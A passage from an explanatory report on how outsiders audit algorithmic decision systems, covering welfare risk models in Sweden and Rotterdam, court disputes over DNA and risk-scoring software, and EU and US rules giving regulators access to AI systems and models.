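| People without a degree | 3.31 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| People with below-median income | 2.97 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence is clearest for women. Random checks showed that they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them less often. The other rows are harder to interpret because the measures conflict. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 applicants, of whom 8,000 have made no mistake. The model flags 200 people in the first group, 120 of them correctly, and 80 people in the second, 40 of them correctly. Its flags are right more often in the first group (60% against 50%), but it wrongly flags 80 people there, twice as many as in the second. An agency that wants productive investigations will care more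 about the share of flags that are correct, while an applicant who has made no mistake will care more about the risk of being wrongly flagged.

These ratios compare small numbers, since the model selected only about one application in 190. Most people in every group never faced an investigation. The data was seven years old when the reporters published their findings. It came in separate files for gender, income and other characteristics, so they couldn't check whether migrant women fared worst. They also didn't have the model's inputs, so they couldn't explain why it selected the people it did.

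The agency had a fairness procedure, and the reporters applied it to the 2017 data. A group fails the first step if its share of the people selected by the model is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have selected just over 22% men, or about three and a half women for every man, and still passed this step. A group that fails goes on to a second step, which compares its share of everyone the model selected with its share of the people the model flagged correctly, and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. Only people with higher education failed the first step, and they passed the second, so the model would have passed under the agency's own rules.

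The agency did not dispute the reporters' calculations. It argued that flagging one group more often does not disadvantage that group, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Human review might protect people from wrongly losing their benefits, but they are still investigated on suspicion of fraud.

### The data protection inquiry

Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their findings in November 2024. In June 2025, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry and cited the Lighthouse article as one reason. In its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked how the agency selected parents for checks, what AI it used, whose data it processed, and whether it had assessed the risks to their privacy. Unlike the reporters, IMY could compel the agency to answer. It could also have issued a reprimand, ordered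 changes or, in some cases, imposed a fine.

The agency replied on September 5, 2025, that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. In November, IMY closed the case because the processing it had meant to examine had ended (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)).

The inquiry probably helped end the model's use, since the agency withdrew it after receiving the letter and before replying. But IMY never ruled on whether the model had been lawful. Parents wrongly flagged in earlier years got no finding they could use in a complaint, and the agency did not have to show anyone the code. If a regulator closes a case whenever the system is switched off, an agency can avoid an unfavourable ruling by switching it off in time.

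### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The Swedish agency's main argument for secrecy was that fraudsters would use the information to avoid checks. This is clearly true of some information. Suppose a model flags parents who claim more than five days for a sick child in one month. A parent who knew this could falsely claim up to five days without being flagged, and the agency would struggle to prove that the child had been healthy.

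This kind of cheating requires an input that the applicant can change and the agency can't easily check. A woman can't lower her risk score by learning that the model selects women more often. Lighthouse asked the agency how publishing results for characteristics people can't control would help anyone evade an investigation, and the agency declined to explain.

The agency claimed that parents intentionally took 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year, more than half of all wrong payments under the scheme. It had checked a random sample of applications and counted every one with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating whether the parent meant to cheat. This rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud, while a cutoff of four days would have classed just over 6% that way. The agency used the same argument to avoid saying why it had chosen two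 days, claiming that an explanation would "make it easier for those who want to commit fraud". It is hard to see how it would, since the cutoff was used to produce a statistic.

Rotterdam's experience only partly tests the argument that disclosure helps people avoid investigation. The city handed over its model after it had stopped using it, so nobody could have used the file that way, and it declined to share details of the replacement it was developing. The disclosure did harm privacy, because the city released personal records by mistake. It also informed the public about the 52 young people in the training data and the bias check that nobody had run. The city later agreed that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

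In Sweden, Lighthouse published the 2017 dataset while the model was still in use, months before the agency withdrew its risk profile. The agency had refused to release the data, even though it would not have helped a dishonest parent avoid selection. The data showed whom the model had selected and whether they had made mistakes, but not how the model calculated a score.

An agency could therefore publish results by group while a model is in use, and the model itself after retiring it. Until then, the agency can keep rules that applicants could exploit secret from the public, but the risk of exploitation doesn't justify withholding them from an inspector. IMY, for example, invited the agency it was inspecting to mark which of its answers were confidential. Random checks also make leaked rules less useful, because someone who knows how to get a low score can still be picked by chance.

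### What public audit offices can do

The law gives public audit offices access to public bodies, usually including confidential records, so they don't have to rely on an agency's goodwill or on a badly prepared chart. For *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined how ministries used algorithms, and officials supplied everything the auditors asked for. But access is little help when the public body itself lacks the information. In one case, the responsible minister had no information about the quality of an algorithm and referred the auditors to the supplier.

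A year later the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data and model quality, privacy, IT security and ethics. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three passed: one that matched traffic fines to vehicle owners, one that helped to assess whether people were medically fit to drive, and one that alerted municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments. The other six failed. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly, and the court warned that this could lead to discrimination, among other consequences. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

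The court deliberately chose algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of misuse, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report, makes this point. Most of the nine were technically simple, such as decision trees based on legal rules, and many of the failings concerned contracts, passwords and missing checks, which an auditor can find without reproducing any scores.

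Audit offices can publish and recommend, but they usually can't order an agency to stop. The Dutch minister responsible for digital policy promised to act on the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 findings, but the court called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). In 2024 the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the official register (DutchNews.nl, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024).

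Dutch inspectors have since examined more than documentation. In February 2026 they reported that a system the probation service uses to help predict reoffending in about 44,000 cases a year was wrong 20% of the time (DutchNews.nl (2026)). Judges use the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release.

New York State's Comptroller, who had also examined the city's enforcement of its hiring law, published a follow-up audit of New York City's own use of AI on August 27, 2026. The original 2023 audit covered agencies including the police and the child welfare service, and made three recommendations. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only "partially implemented" all three by April 2026. It still had not set requirements for approving AI tools, defined acceptable uses, or created procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias.

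The city had made some progress, including guidance on generative AI, a steering committee and the beginnings of a risk-assessment process. But it relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Without a complete inventory, it is unclear whether that reflects better reporting, more tools or both.

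This audit covered management and did not measure whether any particular tool treated New Yorkers fairly. To measure that, the Comptroller's staff would have to pick a tool and test it, as the reporters did in Rotterdam. The city may soon have its own office for such work. A 2025 law requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the tools city agencies use, assess their risks and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. As of August, the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

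## Courts and the trade-secret objection

A state auditor can demand an agency's records, but a defendant whom a program has linked to a murder, or a teacher it has rated poorly, usually has to ask a court for access. The company that wrote the program often objects that its workings are a trade secret. Unlike a buyer, defendants and employees have no contract in which to settle confidentiality terms in advance, so a judge has to decide what they may see and on what conditions.

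### What makes something a trade secret

The Texas Attorney General applies a typical definition to public records, under which information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Source code usually qualifies. The protection doesn't expire, but it doesn't stop a rival from working out the same methods independently.

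A vendor can lose a trade secret by carelessly posting its code on a public website or sending it to customers who have not promised confidentiality. Competitors can then learn its methods, and no court can undo that. If the vendor shows the code to an expert bound by a contract or court order, the information remains secret. The expert may use it only for the agreed purpose, competitors still don't have it, and imposing the duty counts as a reasonable measure to protect it. Software companies rely on the same principle when they hire programmers. The vendor still takes some risk because the expert might break the duty.

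Trade-secret law is a better reason for setting conditions on an inspection than for refusing one. New Jersey's statute, for example, lets an owner withhold a trade secret only if secrecy will not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

### The DNA software in State v. Pickett

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, is the most detailed American ruling on such an inspection. In April 2017, two gunmen in Jersey City fired into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the gun were unsuitable for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele identified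 Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver.

TrueAllele interprets samples that contain very little DNA or a mixture from several people. It produces a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means the data would be 1,000 times more probable if the suspect had contributed DNA than if they had not. It does not mean that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to one. The program has to model how DNA degrades, how laboratory copying creates false signals, and how fragments go missing, and each modelling choice can change the ratio.

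Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method. Cybergenetics first offered to let a defence expert view it at a time and place the company chose, while supervised and filmed. The expert could take only handwritten notes and had to surrender them afterwards. The company later dropped its demand for the notes and several other conditions, and prosecutors offered their own office as the venue. The two sides still disagreed on the main conditions.

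| | Prosecution's final offer | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | By hand only, with no copying or photographs | Notes, screenshots and short extracts of code for the expert's report |
| Examining the code | Viewing it under supervision | Using whatever software the review required |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic liability of $1 million, even for negligence, backed by $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions for a wilful breach |

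Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and invented TrueAllele, had argued that the code was too dense for a review to be practical. At ten lines an hour, reading its 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. The Appellate Division used this estimate against the company, because an expert with only a pen and a screen would have to read the code in roughly that way. An expert who can search the code and run parts of it doesn't need to read every line.

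In February 2021 the appeals court reversed the trial judge's refusal of access and held that defendants can see the code of novel DNA software if they show a particular need for it. A judge must consider whether a request has a rational basis, including support from expert testimony; how specific it is; how a court could protect the company's property; and any other relevant facts of the case.

Pickett's request met this test. His expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had explained in a 24-page declaration what he needed and why, and had reviewed two similar programs before. The court ordered disclosure of the code and records of testing, design, bugs and changes, all under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. It left the exact terms to the trial judge but criticised the automatic $1 million penalty. A model order from the federal court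 in Northern California, which handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, contains no such penalty and lets experts print portions of code.

The practice of TrueAllele's main competitor, STRmix, also weakens the claim that a controlled inspection would ruin the business. STRmix's owners make its source code available to defence experts on request, according to PR Newswire's *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (2019).

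### Can testing replace reading the code?

Perlin's better argument was that people can find out whether the program works without seeing its code. "Lawyers read, scientists test," he told Forensic Magazine (*Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*). Laboratories can mix DNA from known people, run the program and see whether it identifies them. By 2021, TrueAllele had undergone 36 such validation studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. According to Upturn, a group that filed a brief in the case, the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than any of the studies.

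The court relied heavily on the history of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of cases. When a federal judge ordered its release to the defence, Adams found that it sometimes dropped certain DNA locations from the calculation without telling the user. Published descriptions of the program did not mention this step, and validation studies had not exposed it. Prosecutors in Pickett's case later cited a paper, co-written by a creator of STRmix, that called the step "minor and largely innocuous" and reported finding it through testing. But the paper said the step had been "rediscovered", and testers know better where to look after someone else has read the code.

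The court's other example was weaker. The court began its opinion by crediting a review of STRmix's code with finding errors, but conceded much later in the opinion that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) published a list of comments in the briefs about its software that it considered incorrect.

Testing is also limited when likelihood ratios reach the trillions. If a program's ratios are right, no more than about one in 10,000 people who did not contribute to a mixture should get a ratio of 10,000 or higher. An expert could roughly check that claim with 27,000 non-contributor profiles, but checking a ratio of 11.5 trillion the same way would take many trillions of comparisons. Reading the code can't prove that such a number is right either, but it can show whether the program performs the calculation its makers have published.

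### After Pickett

Prosecutors asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the trial court issued a protective order on March 1, 2021. Three weeks later, prosecutors sought leave to appeal again. *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings, records no later step in the case.

The reasoning in *Pickett* soon persuaded a federal judge in Pittsburgh. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania cited it in ordering disclosure under a protective order. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that the defence was at first limited to a read-only iPad and pen-and-paper notes, but later won a copy that its experts could run. Ellis then pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on what the experts had found.

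Most courts, however, have refused access to source code. Eighteen had already done so for TrueAllele before Pickett, and New York's highest court upheld another refusal in *The People v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022). In March 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey did the same in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). Judge Bove wrote that prosecutors only had to show that the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, and that this did not require the source code.

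The defence in Anderson's case had the algorithm, a log of code changes, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on. TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, had also run five unrelated programs on the same data and got similar likelihood ratios. That is good evidence against a coding error specific to TrueAllele, but the programs could share a mistaken assumption, and Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself.

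Anderson's lawyers had hired an expert who had already seen the code in Ellis's case. He cited an average rate of six errors per thousand lines in software generally, but did not link it to any fault in TrueAllele. Bove counted this against the defence. The protective order from Ellis's case restricted what the expert could reveal, but the lawyers had not asked for it to be relaxed. The public therefore still doesn't know whether the experts found anything important when they read the code, which was the only stage of that inspection to be completed.

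Defendants also don't always use the access available to them. Lemieux (2025) describes *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a murder case that involved the DNA analysis software STRmix. Computer scientists testified for the defence that a comprehensive review was essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. The judge admitted the DNA evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument. A full review takes a great deal of expert time, and few defendants can pay for it.

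### Scores that people could not check

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. In 2012 it announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. SAS kept its algorithms secret from both the district and the teachers, so neither could recalculate a score. The district said that it gave teachers general explanations and that the score was only one factor in a dismissal.

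In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that the teachers could take their claim to trial, because the Constitution requires a public employer to give them a fair chance to contest a dismissal. The court did not order SAS to hand anything over. The district admitted that scores could contain mistakes, and said that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's.

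The judge wrote that if a public agency makes such decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch (2017), *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). Under this remedy, SAS can keep its code a trade secret, but the district can't use the scores to dismiss people. The ruling allowed the case to continue and did not finally decide that the policy was unconstitutional. The district settled that October and agreed to stop using the scores for dismissals (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*).

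Wisconsin's Supreme Court had been more tolerant a year earlier, in State v. Loomis. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, both charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. He was rated high risk on every scale. The program's developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighted the inputs, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the scores.

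The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, with limits. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Presentence reports must also warn judges that the way the tool weighs its factors is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

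The court reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into his score, such as his criminal record. That would let him catch a clerk's error in the number of arrests, but not find out whether the program gave those arrests too much weight, which was what he wanted to investigate. The warnings have the same weakness, because a judge who knows that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it. Houston's solution is harsher on the agency but makes more sense when nobody can verify the score. Sentencing judges, however, consider a good deal of other evidence, unlike the school district.

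### What European law requires

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided Dun & Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions with serious effects on them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information, but the Vienna enforcement authority declined to act, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice.

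The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach her result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula would not meet that standard, and neither would a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The court suggested that the company might explain how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. An adequate answer might therefore tell an applicant that her two recent changes of address lowered her score by 40 points, and that with one move she would have passed. (These details are invented.)

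Such an explanation would let CK correct an error or dispute how much her addresses counted. It would not show whether the scoring system treats women or immigrants unfairly, because that would require comparing many people's scores. The ruling gives an individual a right to an explanation, a much narrower right than one to audit the company.

A company that claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, not just leave it out. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest against the person's, case by case, and decides how much that person may see. The EU Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

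This is a better arrangement than in Loomis's case, where Northpointe's claim of secrecy prevailed without anyone examining the weights. But the authority needs staff who can understand the material. After CK won in an Austrian court, the enforcement authority accepted the company's incomplete answer.

### Privilege in Mobley v. Workday

Companies can also withhold evidence on grounds other than trade secrecy. Derek Mobley and three other job applicants are suing Workday, which makes hiring software, in federal court in California. They allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The age claim is a proposed nationwide action for applicants aged 40 and over.

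On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for the data from Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. In late August, CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) still described the ruling as the latest guidance on how such cases will proceed. A later ruling narrowed the plaintiffs' claims, but the case continues.

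For an auditor, privilege is a harder obstacle than trade secrecy. A judge can order a vendor to reveal a trade secret to someone who needs it, under conditions that protect its commercial value, but normally won't override attorney-client privilege because the other side needs the material, even if the recipient promises to keep it confidential. This protection gives companies a reason to have lawyers direct their bias tests, as DLA Piper had suggested for reviews of New York's hiring audits. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, though, so if plaintiffs can get applicants' records and the tool's recommendations from Workday or the employers that use it, their own expert can calculate selection rates.

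Companies also guard their customer lists closely, but Workday's has caused less trouble. In August 2025 Workday told the court it would compile a list of employers that had used three of its AI features and send it to a third-party administrator.

### Ways to inspect a secret

Protective orders give the inspecting expert the most freedom. Under terms like those Pickett's lawyers proposed, the expert can run the program, search the code, copy short extracts and consult a statistician who has agreed to the same conditions. The vendor's main risk is a leak, which it might never be able to trace. A court can punish the person responsible but can't make the information secret again. An order can reduce this risk by barring experts who work for competitors and limiting how much code anyone may print.

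This arrangement also harms the public, because the expert's findings usually stay sealed. After the review of New York's DNA program, the judge lifted the protective order and the news organisation ProPublica published the code. A less drastic order could let the expert describe any serious fault publicly without quoting the code. Defendants elsewhere would then know what to ask for, and the vendor would lose little of commercial value.

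In a supervised inspection room, the vendor keeps the code on a computer with no internet connection. This makes large-scale copying very difficult, though a skilled inspector can still remember a clever method. The inspection can be thorough if the computer has the right tools and enough data to test the program, and if the visits can last for weeks. An inspector with only a pen and a read-only screen could check a few suspected faults at most. The supervisor should not work for the vendor when the vendor's founder is also the prosecution's witness, as Perlin was, because watching what the inspector examines would reveal the defence's strategy.

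A court can also appoint a neutral expert, who can receive everything and report to both sides. The vendor then has to trust only one person, whom neither side employs. But this expert answers the court's questions and has less reason than a defence expert to keep pursuing an awkward detail. The Appellate Division thought someone acting for the defendant should evaluate the software. A neutral expert is more attractive when many people have the same complaint and none could afford a review, as with Houston's teachers. The parties still need to see the expert's methods and question the conclusions.

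The vendor risks least when it shows the material to the judge alone. The other side's inspector can then only suggest what the judge should look for. This works for deciding whether a document contains a secret, or whether a company's explanation of a credit score matches its list of weights. To check 170,000 lines of code, a judge would need a technical adviser with the same access and the same duty of confidence as a neutral expert.

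## What governments may demand to see

Regulators with inspection powers don't have to persuade a judge to grant access in each case, as Corey Pickett's lawyers had to. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates extensive powers of this kind. The act bans a few uses of AI and imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that selects job applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who gets public benefits, as well as AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

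### Documents and data first, source code last

Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products already on sale, enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. For a bank's AI, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the system's provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must hand over the documents showing that the system meets the act's requirements. The provider must also hand over any automatically generated logs it controls.

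*Article 74*, in the European Commission's edition of the act, also gives authorities "full access" to the documentation and the provider's training and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can ask for remote access through a software interface. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after they have tried tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

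Suppose applicants complain that a hiring tool rejects people over 50. The authority could read the provider's tests for age bias, count the older people in the training data, and submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in age. If the older applicant in each pair consistently scores lower, the authority has good evidence of a problem without seeing any code. If the scores vary erratically and the provider can't explain them, the authority has grounds to ask for the code.

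This order is sensible for most complaints, but an authority that has to show its other checks were insufficient before it can see the code may never find out that they were. In Rotterdam, the data showed how few young people the city had trained its model on, but only the code revealed a bias check that nobody had run.

Article 74 does not mention a model's weights. The EU's general rules on product inspections partly make up for this by letting authorities buy a product under a false identity, test it and reverse-engineer it. Old decisions may be harder to investigate, because providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. If someone loses a job opportunity in January and complains in August, the logs may already have been deleted.

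### Which systems need an outside assessor

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a "conformity assessment" of whether the system meets the act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses that the act lists, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. The CE mark on a hiring or credit-scoring tool, and probably on a welfare model like Rotterdam's, will therefore represent the provider's own judgement.

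| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, benefits, policing, migration and courts | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The provider if it has fully applied official EU standards, otherwise an outside assessor |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, when they need outside assessment | A market surveillance authority |
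| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever must assess the product under its own safety law |

A national authority approves the outside assessors, called notified bodies. These bodies get full access to the training and test data and can run their own tests if they doubt the provider's. If every other reasonable method fails, they can also demand the trained model and its parameters.

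Under the amended act on EUR-Lex, adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself trigger an outside assessment. But a manufacturer otherwise allowed to assess its own product may do so only if it has applied official standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The EU's legislators limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had more experience with product safety than with software that scores people. That concern was reasonable in 2024, since a certifier who can test a lift may not know how to test a recruitment model. It is also a reason to review the exemption from outside assessment as assessors gain experience. Under the current rules, the people most likely to be harmed by a biased hiring tool have to rely on the provider's own assessment until a regulator investigates.

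The act handles claimed exemptions better than New York's hiring law does. If a provider believes its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, despite being on the high-risk list, because it performs only a minor task, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can then see which companies to question. The July 2026 amendments weakened this requirement slightly by no longer requiring the entry to summarize the provider's grounds.

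### What applies in December 2026

Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the high-risk rules, so a regulator can't yet use Article 74 to check whether a hiring tool meets them.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) |
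| The Commission's power to evaluate those models and fine their providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Even after December 2027, the rules will not apply to every high-risk system. A hiring tool already on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change. A vendor therefore has some reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, although few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long.

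The Omnibus also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act. With some exceptions, the office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. It can order companies to preserve data, give it access to their systems and explain how those systems work. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

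The power to order access matters more than the physical inspections, which may be less useful than they sound because many leading AI companies develop their models in the United States. The AI Office supervises Grok, for example, because X is a very large platform. The new ban covers systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards. The office could order X's owner to explain Grok's safeguards and let officials test them, without waiting for an auditor to decide whether to give an opinion under the Digital Services Act.

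### Looking inside general-purpose models

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the act requires and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the basis of all further enforcement, because officials can't judge a provider without knowing what its model can do and how the model was trained. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

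If the information isn't enough, *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate their "systemic risks", particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. Its request must give reasons and a deadline. The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

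The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how far this access can go. Officials can ask for the weights, the code and the computers that run the model, and for tools to inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. They can ask for everything that the provider's own employees can use. They can also specify how fast the model must respond, so that a company can't give them a connection too slow for thousands of tests. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

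The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could see the test questions and train its next model on them. But the same logs would help identify anyone who copied material without permission. The regulation permits switching them off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, so officials have to weigh the risk of revealing the test questions against the risk of being unable to trace copying.

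The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Before choosing one, it must consider any shared ownership or staff with an AI provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. The Commission may still have trouble finding people who are both independent and experienced, because some of the best-qualified specialists learned to test these models by working with the companies that make them.

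Article 78 limits what officials and experts may do with the material. They must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The article also protects the effectiveness of inspections and audits, so a company can't use confidentiality as a reason to refuse access.

Articles 91 and 92 do not require the Commission to announce that it has asked for information or started an evaluation, so a lack of public cases since August is weak evidence of how often officials have used these powers. However, the AI Office must publish its decision when it makes a formal finding against an AI system under its new powers.

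### When a company may do without an outside evaluator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must test the most capable models for systemic risks and also have qualified, independent external evaluators do so. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model.

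A company may release a model without using external evaluators first if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. This avoids repeating expensive work for a minor update. The company is also exempt if it searches early, for instance with a public call, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. It has to justify using either exemption in its report to the AI Office.

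The second exemption addresses a real shortage of qualified evaluators, but it also gives the company a good deal of control, because the company runs the search. Evaluators qualify only if they have expertise in the particular risk, adequate information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. The company could offer too little money or time and then report that nobody suitable was available. The AI Office can check that claim by asking who applied and what terms the company offered them.

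### American states ask for disclosure, and one asks for an audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess both those risks and its precautions against them. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, which could be not at all.

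New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes laws of this kind as requiring companies to assess and disclose their risks, without independent verification.

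In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own published framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must receive all the necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

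The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied". If it hasn't, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state. As Levi and colleagues describe the law, an auditor who finds substantial compliance does not have to explain smaller deviations, so whether a deviation must be explained depends on what the auditor considers substantial.

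The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer that skips its audit up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine for refusing an evaluation would be $300 million. Bad publicity might be a stronger incentive than the Illinois fine, because people will notice if a leading AI company has no report to publish.

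### Three proposals in Congress

The US government has no equivalent of Article 92. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a nonbinding safety accord with the White House. On December 3 they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

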